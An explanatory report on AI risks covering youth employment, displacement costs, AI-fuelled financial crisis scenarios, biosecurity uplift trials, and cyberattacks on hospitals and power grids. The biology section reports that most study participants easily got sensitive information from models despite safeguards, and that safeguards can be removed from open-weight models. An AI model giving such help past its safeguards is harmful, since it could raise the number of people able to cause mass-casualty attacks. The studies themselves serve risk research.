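Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to track employment by workers' age and their occupation's exposure to AI, meaning roughly how many of its tasks AI could perform or speed up. By September 2025, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. The estimate adjusts for problems at individual firms, so mass layoffs at a struggling company aren't counted as an effect of AI. Employment among experienced workers in the same occupations did not fall.

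The three economists revised the study in August 2026. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the employment gap between exposed young workers and less exposed people of the same age grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Employment among the exposed workers was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. Because employment in the less exposed group may itself have risen, this doesn't mean that AI has abolished a fifth of the exposed workers' jobs.

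Several details point to AI as the cause. The gap comes mostly from reduced hiring, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where they use it more as an assistant. Young people have fared worst in work that relies on written, standardised knowledge, which AI can reproduce easily, while experienced people have gained in work that depends on practice and judgement. The gap also remains when the economists leave out technology firms, or allow for remote work and rising interest rates.

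Other details point away from AI as the cause. The gap shrinks after adjusting for education, some of it opened before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to the exact method. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early indicators and do not say that AI caused the gap.

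Timing is the critics' best argument. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements in exposed occupations were already falling faster than others before the launch. AI can hardly have caused a decline that began when it could do so little. But SIEPR points out that once Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for such influences, the fall among young workers became noticeable only in 2024. AI was a more plausible cause by then, so the controls strengthen the case for a recent effect but weaken the case for one that began in 2022.

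Erika McEntarfer, who ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics until August 2025, said at a Stanford conference in 2026 that unemployment was rising in the occupations most exposed to AI "but much more slowly" than for everyone else, according to SIEPR's *AI's on the job*. In a later SIEPR brief, she, Neale Mahoney and Karsen Wahal report that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth.

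A difference of 0.08 points hardly justifies "much more slowly". The exposed workers also started from a lower unemployment rate, so an equal rise in points is a larger proportional rise for them. EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025), the Economic Innovation Group study that the brief updates, notes that they are better paid, better educated and less often unemployed. The comparison does show that the general weakening of the job market since 2022 has not fallen mainly on people whose work AI can do.

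McEntarfer and Brynjolfsson could both be right, because official statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but never found a first job therefore doesn't raise the unemployment rate for programmers. If AI mainly prevents hiring, that rate will leave out some of the people AI harms.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoided this problem by looking at recent graduates aged 22–25, whatever their occupation. They examined June to August 2026 because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year. They found no significant increase in unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the unemployment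 rate by almost two points, but there was still no significant jump in 2026. The national survey they used is much smaller than ADP's records, so they could have missed a modest effect, but probably not a large one.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that unemployment had risen over three years for both young graduates and young people without a college education. The second group is much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, so AI can't easily explain both increases.

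Even if AI caused the whole decline in entry-level work exposed to it, the national effect would be small. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that the share of young workers (aged 20–24) employed in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4% to 15.5% between November 2022 and September 2025. This age group makes up about 9% of the labour force, so the shift involves less than 0.1% of all workers. AI has most likely reduced entry-level hiring in some office occupations since about 2024, which matters a great deal to the people affected but barely shows in national totals.

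### What a lost job costs

People who lose a long-held job usually earn less for years, even after they find another. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter used American social security records from 1974 to 2008 to compare men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs with similar men who kept theirs. They added up the difference in earnings over the twenty years after the layoff, giving later losses less weight than immediate ones. The average loss was worth 1.4 years of previous pay for men laid off when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years for those laid off when it was above 8%.

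Workers who lose jobs that AI can do may fare worse than other displaced workers. According to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei found that people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers. They were also about ten percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. In Goldman's records, which go back to 1979, workers displaced by earlier technologies had similar trouble, and their real pay grew more slowly for years afterward.

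Among displaced workers in exposed jobs, those aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, while younger ones took three weeks longer. After earlier waves of technological change, young, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over ten years as others did. The people AI seems to be affecting most at present are therefore among those who recover best from losing a job. But many of them were never hired, and estimates based on layoffs don't measure how that affects them.

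Pay after a layoff has already worsened, whatever the cause. Among long-serving employees who lost full-time jobs in 2023–2025 and found full-time work again, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey, which covered 2021–2023.

As a rough estimate, a displaced worker who earned $60,000 a year and lost 1.4 years' pay would lose $84,000. At that rate, the 208,000 layoffs in Goldman's count would cost the workers about $17 billion, even if AI caused all of them. Losses would reach $100 billion, the financial catastrophe threshold used by Saeri and colleagues, after about 1.2 million such layoffs, or about 600,000 in a deep recession. These figures cover only the workers' losses. The loss to society would be smaller if their former employers and customers gained from cheaper production.

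### How displacement could become mass unemployment

Joseph Briggs, another Goldman economist, estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers and that slower hiring could reduce employment by a further 3%, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In June he put the number of displaced workers at about 15 million over a decade. These estimates are uncertain. In August 2025, he and a colleague estimated that 6–7% of workers would be displaced, within a range of 3–14%, using the same assumption that AI would raise productivity by 15%.

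Displacing 15 million people over ten years would mean 125,000 a month, which a labour market with 1.6 million layoffs and 5.4 million hires a month could probably absorb. Over two years, it would mean 625,000 a month. Unemployment would rise by roughly the number of people displaced each month multiplied by the number of months they take to find work. The table applies this formula to a workforce of 167 million, the size that Briggs's figures imply.

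| Pace of displacement | Extra unemployment if finding work takes three months | Extra unemployment if it takes nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million over ten years | 0.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 15 million over two years | 1.1 points | 3.4 points |

The same number of people lose their jobs in all four cases. Even the worst case would raise unemployment only from 4.0% to about 7.4%. For unemployment to reach 10%, the bottom of the range Amodei once predicted, workers displaced at the faster pace would have to take an average of 16 months to find a job.

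That could happen if AI took over work in many occupations at once, so that the obvious next job was disappearing too. Falling spending would make it more likely. People who lose their pay buy less, and restaurants and shops then lay off staff whose work no AI can do. A central bank can cut interest rates to revive spending, but lower rates don't give workers the skills for a new occupation.

Recessions also seem to speed up automation. Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy was growing. It dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never fully recovered. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. If AI follows this pattern, a recession would cause more automation,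 and the resulting layoffs would deepen the recession.

In the past this feedback was fairly weak. Productivity gains from new technology raised unemployment by only 0.1–0.2 percentage points more when it was already rising than at other times. AI could have a stronger effect because it reaches so many kinds of office work at once. Only 25% of American workplaces were using it by late 2026, and SIEPR notes that most adopters use it for a narrow set of tasks, so the calm of the past four years is weak evidence about what would happen after wide adoption.

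The political writer Richard Hanania thinks employers will hold back from replacing workers with AI because managers like having people to boss around, want someone to share the blame when things go wrong, and feel bad about dismissing staff. These motives probably do save jobs while profits are good, but acting on them would be expensive in a slump.

Goldman expects the American economy to grow by 2.4% in 2027 without a recession, and expects AI to affect jobs more in the years after. On this view, most of the damage before 2030 would come in the last two or three years of the decade. The size of the damage would depend heavily on whether there was a recession in those years, which a collapse in AI investment could cause.

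## Could AI set off a financial crisis?

Investors have bet so much on AI that a crisis could follow if it earns less than they expect. A crisis could also follow if AI succeeds so quickly that it ruins established firms and their lenders. And AI systems that trade or manage money could all respond to bad news in the same way, turning an ordinary fall in prices into a panic. Central banks have warned mostly about the first risk, which is also the one with the best figures.

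### How much money is at stake

By June 2026 the big technology companies had committed more than $700 billion to AI for the year, according to The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*. That is about 2% of American GDP, although some of the money goes abroad. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6% of GDP a year. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his estimate in October and said this would exceed what the country spent on building its railways, power grid or internet.

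More and more of the money for AI is borrowed. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts the share at 10%, up from less than 1% in 2024, as reported by Stan (2026) in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*. Other companies are borrowing too, and total AI debt issued in 2026 had already reached about $450 billion by the start of October, according to Dina (2026) in *‘Not everybody always wins’*.

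The Bank of England also estimates that hyperscalers have slightly more than $4 trillion of debts and other commitments. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this includes leases, purchase agreements and guarantees, and measures what the companies might have to pay, not what they have lost. They can meet most of these commitments out of revenue if AI sells well, but otherwise they will still owe rent on buildings they no longer need.

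Some of the financing is circular, meaning suppliers fund their own customers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker can report $10 billion in sales and owns part of a growing customer, but none of that money came from people who use AI.

IMF officials examined 14 such deals made since 2023, in which investors bought about $300 billion in shares and lent $650 billion in return for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). If the AI companies get into trouble, the investors lose that revenue just as their shares and loans fall in value. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk".

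In November 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, put circular financing at just over $1 trillion, about two thirds of it debt, and described the total as relatively small but fast-growing, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (2026). The size isn't very reassuring, because American subprime mortgages, the risky home loans behind the 2008 crisis, came to about $1.3 trillion in 2007. They did so much damage because many were held by banks that had little capital and relied on short-term borrowing. So the total matters less than who would bear the losses, which is hard to find out when companies keep so many obligations off their balance sheets.

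### If AI disappoints investors

Competition between developers might make AI so cheap that every office uses it but no developer earns enough to repay the loans on its data centres. The IMF's worst-case scenario, which 凤凰网 describes, includes both AI working less well than expected and AI companies making much less money than expected. A crash is therefore possible even if AI keeps improving and replacing workers.

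A crisis would probably begin with a fall in AI companies' share prices. When an AI company's shares fall, it has more trouble raising money and cancels some of its orders for chips and buildings. Its suppliers then earn less, so their shares fall too. Companies that borrowed heavily to build data centres lose the tenants whose rent they needed to repay the debt, and some of them default. Their lenders become more cautious and charge other businesses higher interest. Meanwhile, households whose pensions and savings have shrunk spend less, so shops and restaurants cut staff.

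The weakest borrowers are likely to be smaller firms that rent out computing power, since they have more debt and lower profits than the hyperscalers. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, one of these firms, fell in October 2026 as investors worried about borrowing costs and AI companies' profits. Two Australian data-centre companies postponed plans to sell shares to the public.

Late profits can be as dangerous as none. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, named them as one of the risks in November, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for an expected surge in internet traffic. The surge came too late for WorldCom, which went bankrupt in 2002. Georgieva thinks investors are making a similar mistake about timing, because people tend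 to overestimate a new technology's earnings in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

An AI crash could also start with something unrelated to AI. War in the Middle East has kept oil above $100 a barrel, and many governments have to pay more to borrow. Higher interest rates reduce today's value of distant profits, which are most of what AI investors are paying for. The Bank of England thinks AI companies' demand for capital could itself be pushing up interest rates worldwide.

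A crash becomes a financial crisis only if losses spread to lenders that the rest of the economy depends on. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warns that AI financing has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one market more likely to reach others. It could spread through hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds that often trade with borrowed money. A fund that loses money on AI shares may have to sell government bonds to repay its lenders. If many funds do so at once, governments and home buyers have to pay more to borrow.

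The IMF tested how the world's banks would cope with a severe downturn. Most kept enough capital, but banks with 22% of global banking assets ended up with less than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. Those banks have growing links with investment funds and other lenders outside the banking system, so trouble could spread in either direction. The test suggests that banks have become somewhat less able to absorb a shock, though it doesn't show that an AI crash would be severe enough to cause such capital shortfalls.

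Markets had a small test in November 2026, when companies on America's Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week. Some hedge funds reduced their borrowing, which made the falls worse. But the damage to other markets was limited and prices partly recovered, according to Morningstar's account of the Bank of England's findings. Georgieva said that week that she expected markets to fall "perhaps a little bit more" but did not expect a major fall, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise* (2026).

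### If AI succeeds too fast

In early 2026 investors sold software shares heavily because they feared that AI agents would do the work customers had been paying software companies for. The older companies seemed less valuable to them because AI looked more capable, not because it had disappointed them.

Falling share prices hurt the owners of those companies, but debt spreads the harm to lenders. Suppose a software company has $300 million in annual sales and $220 million in costs, which leaves $80 million. It pays $50 million of that in interest on its loans. If AI competitors force it to cut its prices by 10%, and its costs and number of customers stay the same, sales fall to $270 million, which leaves just enough to pay the interest. A price cut of 15% would leave the company $15 million short of its interest payments, even if its product were still good.

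Software companies have borrowed a lot from private credit funds, which raise money from investors and lend it directly to businesses. Pension funds and insurers invest in these funds, and Vamvakidis and Wu warn that many of these investors rely on the same few asset managers and could sell at the same time. Some direct lenders have also promised to lend to their borrowers whenever they ask. In a downturn, worried companies would ask for that money, leaving lenders with less to lend to others.

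Households could come under pressure next. Banks consider well-paid accountants and programmers safe borrowers because they have rarely been out of work for long. If AI put many of them out of work at once, banks would face losses on mortgages they had considered among their safest. These workers also spend a lot, so businesses that depend on their spending would suffer even if most of the workers kept paying their mortgages.

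There is little sign of this so far. Unemployment is low, and AI has mostly reduced hiring of young people, who are less likely to have a mortgage. But lenders to companies could suffer much earlier than mortgage lenders, because investors may stop refinancing a software company's debt as soon as they expect AI to replace it, even while its sales are growing.

If AI succeeds, it also produces gains that it wouldn't if it disappointed. When the software company cuts its prices by 10%, for example, its customers save $30 million a year. As with jobs, much depends on how fast the change happens. If lenders have time to write off bad loans gradually, an industry can shrink without causing a crisis, as many have before.

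### If AI systems all sell at once

Funds have used computers to trade for decades, but modern AI could make them behave more alike, because many may rely on the same few models and data. *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) urges central banks to learn more about where financial firms use AI and whether it leads them to buy and sell the same assets at the same time. It also points out that AI speeds up trading and lending decisions, which would give officials less time to step in.

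Suppose twenty funds each hold $50 billion of shares and use the same AI model to manage risk. One morning prices become unusually volatile, and every fund follows the model's recommendation to sell a tenth of its shares. That is a sensible precaution for any one fund, but together they try to sell $100 billion of shares within minutes. Prices fall sharply, which makes the market more volatile and triggers another recommendation to sell. If the funds had used different models, some would probably have bought shares when prices first fell.

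In October 1987, long before modern AI, many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as prices fell. Their selling helped push the Dow Jones index of American shares down 22.6% in one day. In May 2010 automated trading contributed to a "flash crash", in which the same index lost about 9% before recovering most of it within the hour. No recession followed either crash.

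Trading systems that behave alike are more likely to make a crisis worse than to cause one. A sudden fall does lasting damage when it hits investors who have borrowed too much, because they have to sell before prices can recover. AI companies and the hedge funds that own their shares have both been borrowing heavily, so forced selling could add to the losses if AI falls short of investors' expectations.

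Banks' reliance on the same technology is another weakness, since an attack on one widely used supplier could stop many of them from working at once. Vamvakidis and Wu report that in over 70% of cases so far in 2026, attackers exploited a software flaw before its maker had any real time to fix it, more than twice the share in 2021. They expect advanced AI to speed up both attack and defence. A cyberattack that froze payments for several days could start a crisis even if every AI company were profitable.

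### What a 20% fall in share prices would cost

In the IMF's worst case, American share prices fall by 20% and world output in 2028 is 1.1% lower than it would otherwise be. A rough calculation for the United States shows how falling share prices could reduce output.

Suppose American households own $50 trillion of shares, directly or through pensions and investment funds. A 20% fall in share prices would cost them $10 trillion on paper. They would cut their spending by far less, because many of them had no plans to sell. Economists usually estimate that people spend a few cents less per year for every dollar of share wealth they lose. At three cents, annual spending would fall by $300 billion, or 0.9% of a GDP of about $32 trillion. The table applies the same assumptions to falls as large as those in the dot-com bust, when internet and telecoms shares collapsed, and in the 2008 crisis.

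| Fall in share prices | Wealth lost | Fall in yearly spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the IMF's worst case | $10 trillion | $300 billion | 0.9% |
| 49%, as in 2000–02 | $24.5 trillion | $735 billion | 2.3% |
| 57%, as in 2007–09 | $28.5 trillion | $855 billion | 2.7% |

Companies would cut investment too. If the big technology companies cut their $700 billion of AI spending by 30%, or $210 billion, American output would fall by about $105 billion, since perhaps half of that money would have gone on imported chips and equipment. Adding the consumer spending lost because of the 20% fall in share prices brings the total to about $400 billion, or 1.3% of GDP. If people spent two or five cents less for each dollar of lost wealth, instead of three, the total would range from about 1% to 2% of GDP. Job losses and tighter credit would add to it, while lower interest rates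 and fewer imported consumer goods would reduce it.

The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so a 1.3% loss there would lower world output by only about 0.3%. Most of the IMF's 1.1% loss would probably have to come from elsewhere, including Asia's exports. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, mostly because of the AI boom, and could drop quickly if chip orders stopped. 凤凰网 reports a slightly different result for the same scenario, a reduction in world growth of up to 1.3 percentage points in 2028 alone. The two figures are not quite consistent, but both point to a loss of a little over 1%.

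The size of a fall in share prices is a poor guide to the economic damage. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about half its value in both the dot-com bust and the 2008 crisis. But in the 2001 recession, American output fell by less than 1%, and unemployment peaked at 6.3% in 2003. After 2007, output fell by about 4%, and unemployment peaked at 10% in 2009. The main difference was debt. Most of the losses in 2000–02 fell on shareholders, who became poorer but didn't owe the money to anyone. In 2008 the losses threatened banks, which then stopped lending even to sound businesses.

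An AI crash could resemble either the dot-com bust or the 2008 crisis. GlobalCapital's *US and world economy at risk from AI bust* reports that the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, saw "echoes" of the dot-com boom in AI investment. As long as companies were paying for that investment mainly out of profits, the dot-com bust was the better comparison. The more they borrow, the more an AI crash could look like 2008, although banks would still have to be heavily exposed to that debt.

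Governments may also find it harder to respond than they did then. The US Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, and in 2008 governments borrowed heavily to rescue banks. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that high public debt and rising inflation now leave much less room for rate cuts or borrowing.

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a loss of 1.1% would be about $1.3 trillion in 2028 alone. That is thirteen times the $100 billion threshold at which Saeri and colleagues' survey counted an event as a catastrophe, even if nobody died. The IMF gives no probability for its worst case, but if it were 10%, to take an illustrative figure, the expected loss for that year would be about $130 billion. In June Georgieva put an AI bust among the "low probability, very high impact risks", according to The Next Web. By her description a financial crisis is a tail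 risk, like a physical catastrophe, although people often treat economic harm as likely but moderate.

### Why the damage could be smaller

The best reason for optimism is that the largest borrowers are very rich. Atsi Sheth, the chief credit officer at the rating agency Moody's, said in October that the hyperscalers had entered the boom with plenty of cash. A company like that can cancel a data centre, report a loss and carry on, which WorldCom could not do. But Stan reports that the hyperscalers' free cash flow, the money left after investment, is falling fast. Their cash also doesn't protect lenders to weaker companies unless a hyperscaler has guaranteed the debt.

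Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimated in October 2025 that AI investment was below 1% of American GDP, whereas earlier technology booms had peaked at 2–5%. That comparison has since become less reassuring, because the 2026 spending commitments equal about 2% of GDP and Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast of 3.6% is well within the earlier range. Staying within that range wouldn't be much comfort anyway, since several of those booms, including the railways and the internet, ended in a crash.

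AI is also doing some economic good already. In 凤凰网's *纳指暴跌后IMF再补刀* (2026), Georgieva gives a "conservative" estimate that AI could add half a percentage point to world growth, and calls 2026 the first year in which it has made a real difference. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to let the economy produce more without necessarily raising prices. If they are right, AI companies have a better chance of earning enough to justify their share prices. But much of today's boost comes from building data centres, which adds to growth whether or not anyone ends up using them. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that AI investment is offsetting the damage from the energy shock. Georgieva described the same dependence by saying the world economy was "standing on one leg".

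A mild crash therefore seems more likely than another 2008, mainly because November's falls did little damage outside the stock market. But that was a brief test, and the Bank of England expects AI companies to need even more financing in 2027. The risk of a serious crisis before 2030 probably depends more on how much of that money they borrow, and from whom, than on how far share prices fall.

### Should a crash count as harm from AI?

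Losses are most clearly harm from AI when they result from using the technology, as when AI replaces a software company or AI systems sell shares during a panic. When investors have misjudged AI's profits, improving the models' behavior wouldn't have prevented the losses, and the remedies Vamvakidis and Wu propose are financial, such as limiting AI companies' borrowing and making banks hold more capital against loans to them.

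The IMF's 1.1% loss is relative to a forecast that already includes the AI boom. If AI added half a percentage point to growth in each of the three years from 2026 to 2028, output would be about 1.5% higher than without it, and a crash that took away 1.1% would still leave the world slightly richer than if the boom had never happened. But the people who lose their jobs or pensions are often not the ones who gained. Counting the crash as economic disruption therefore makes much more sense when asking how many people AI investment could hurt than when asking whether the world would be better off without AI.

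The two kinds of cause would sometimes be hard to separate. The IMF notes that investors could also lose confidence if an advanced AI program got out of control or someone used one in a devastating cyberattack. In the case of an attack, safer models would have prevented both the attack and the crash.

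## How close is AI to causing physical harm on a large scale?

AI has probably contributed to some deaths already, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used it to cause a mass-casualty disaster outside war, or that an AI system has caused one by itself. In the worst scenarios, which involve hundreds of thousands or millions of deaths, an attacker or a faulty system would have to overcome several obstacles. AI is clearly making some of these obstacles easier to overcome, but the evidence on others is thin or out of date.

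### Biological and chemical weapons

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) considers one person or a very small group trying to start an epidemic. They would have to identify a suitable virus, make it in a laboratory, and plan an attack without anyone stopping them. Righetti estimates that even then, only about one attack in five would grow into an epidemic. Aum Shinrikyo, a well-funded Japanese cult with trained scientists, tried to use biological agents in the early 1990s and killed nobody with them. Its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

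AI helps most with the parts of biological work that people can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little biology experience on difficult problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

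The results in a real laboratory were very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt the kinds of tasks needed to make a virus, working with a harmless virus. About half, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. The others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

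With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were signs that AI helped a little. People with AI got further through almost every stage of the work, and 69% of them learned to keep human cells alive, compared with 55% of the others. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

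One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice rather than reading. If so, better models won't help beginners much. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause when they went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one core task, the original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as choosing the right materials, but only 29 of them had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded. Many of the rest had failed before their manual skill could matter, often after bad advice from a model.

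Those 29 may have been the more able participants, so 41% of everyone would not necessarily succeed with good advice. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the trial is a poor guide to what beginners could do now. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills. Both analyses come from SecureBio, a non-profit that works to reduce biological risks, but the trial gives them some support. Its organisers had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the beginners managed it without AI.

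The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, but an attacker could take longer than eight weeks or work with someone experienced. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world.

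Specialists have tended to overestimate how much AI's knowledge helps a beginner in the lab and to underestimate what AI knows. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that, before the trial's results came out, a panel of 77 forecasters and specialists expected 27% of the people with AI to finish the core tasks. The virologists on the panel, who knew the work best, overestimated the most, with a median guess of 40%. In an earlier study, most experts had thought that AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025.

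The earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI passed the troubleshooting test. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the experts' estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.25%. In that scenario, it fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their models hard to trick and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders.

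Safeguards against AI misuse are still incomplete. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have not thoroughly tested many of their safeguards, and that users can remove them from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They also report that 23% of the best-performing AI tools built for biology could be misused. However, as of September 2025, Chin had found no credible claim that AI had suggested a new way to develop a biological weapon. The danger has mostly been that AI could help more people use known methods.

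Righetti's model multiplies the number of people who could make a dangerous virus and evade detection by the share who would try, the chance that an attack spreads, and the likely number of deaths. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and could also help plan the attack, the model's estimate of the number of capable people would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000. The estimated annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a range from 1,200 to 305,000.

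Nobody has shown that AI has reached that point, and in the laboratory trial it didn't raise the success rate. The range is also very wide. Righetti co-wrote both the trial and the Forecasting Research Institute's study, so the two are less independent than they look. But in the model, the main protection is the small number of capable people who attempt such an attack, rather than laboratory skill or policing. Righetti assumes that fewer than one capable person in a million tries in any year. AI could multiply the risk without making anyone more willing to kill, by increasing the number of people capable of an attack.

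Most of this research is about beginners, but trained scientists may be the greater danger. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI will give dangerous help to experts first, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. In Anthropic's tests of its Mythos model, biologists with doctorates wrote much better plans for a biological catastrophe with the model than with only the internet, though none of the plans was fully workable. In September 2026 Anthropic also described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for research that could have supported weapons development, though this is not evidence of five weapons programmes. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, the company blocked the scientists even though no law required it to.

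Researchers have given chemical weapons less attention. In 2022 a small American drug company showed that software for designing medicines could propose 40,000 potentially toxic molecules within six hours. But an attacker would still have to turn one of those molecules into a weapon. A chemical also harms only the people it reaches, so it would take a huge quantity to kill as many people as an epidemic, which can grow from a few infections.

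### Hospitals, power and water

To kill people by hacking, an attacker has to break into a network, reach the systems that patients or residents depend on, and disable them for longer than the staff can manage without them. Hospitals can go back to paper records and send ambulances elsewhere. Power companies can often operate their equipment by hand. Water companies can test the supply and tell people not to drink it.

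AI mostly helps attackers break into computer systems. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent placed in the top 5% of a 2025 cybersecurity competition, and that criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in their operations. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend at exploiting software flaws. It was unclear whether the model was much better in practice at finding new flaws. That matters for defenders, who can only repair the flaws they know about. A model that is good at finding flaws could help them as much as it helps attackers.

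Past cyberattacks show that killing many people is much harder than causing chaos. WannaCry, malware that spread through Britain's National Health Service in 2017, cost the service £92 million, according to *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025). Hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, but researchers found no clear rise in deaths. McGlave and colleagues' American study of hospital ransomware did find a rise. An earlier version of the study estimated that the attacks it covered killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients, or fewer than one per attack.

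At that rate, a thousand similar attacks would kill about 600 to 900 Medicare patients. The number could be much higher if the attacks came at once, because nearby hospitals would have no room for diverted patients. AI could make the biggest difference here, because a criminal group has a limited number of skilled hackers, while AI agents could attack hundreds of hospitals at the same time.

Power cuts can be deadlier, especially long ones. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours, partly by hand. Texas had a longer failure in February 2021, when a winter storm disabled much of the state's power system. More than four million homes and businesses lost electricity, and the state counted 246 deaths linked to the storm. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the economic loss at $80–130 billion.

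The Texas disaster gives a sense of how much harm a cyberattack on a power grid could do, although hackers didn't cause it. Such an attack could pass the $100 billion threshold that Saeri and colleagues use for a catastrophe while killing a few hundred people. To kill a million, it would probably have to leave a very large region without electricity for weeks or months, long enough for water, food and medical supplies to run out. Hackers would therefore have to destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace, or keep regaining access while engineers tried to remove them.

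### War

Armies already have weapons and permission to kill, so an army using AI faces fewer obstacles than a terrorist does. For example, AI can pick out possible targets from phone records and aerial images, or steer a drone after jamming has cut off its pilot. It causes additional deaths only if it makes a mistake or makes targets so easy to find that an army attacks many more of them. The people in charge also have to approve its recommendations without checking them properly.

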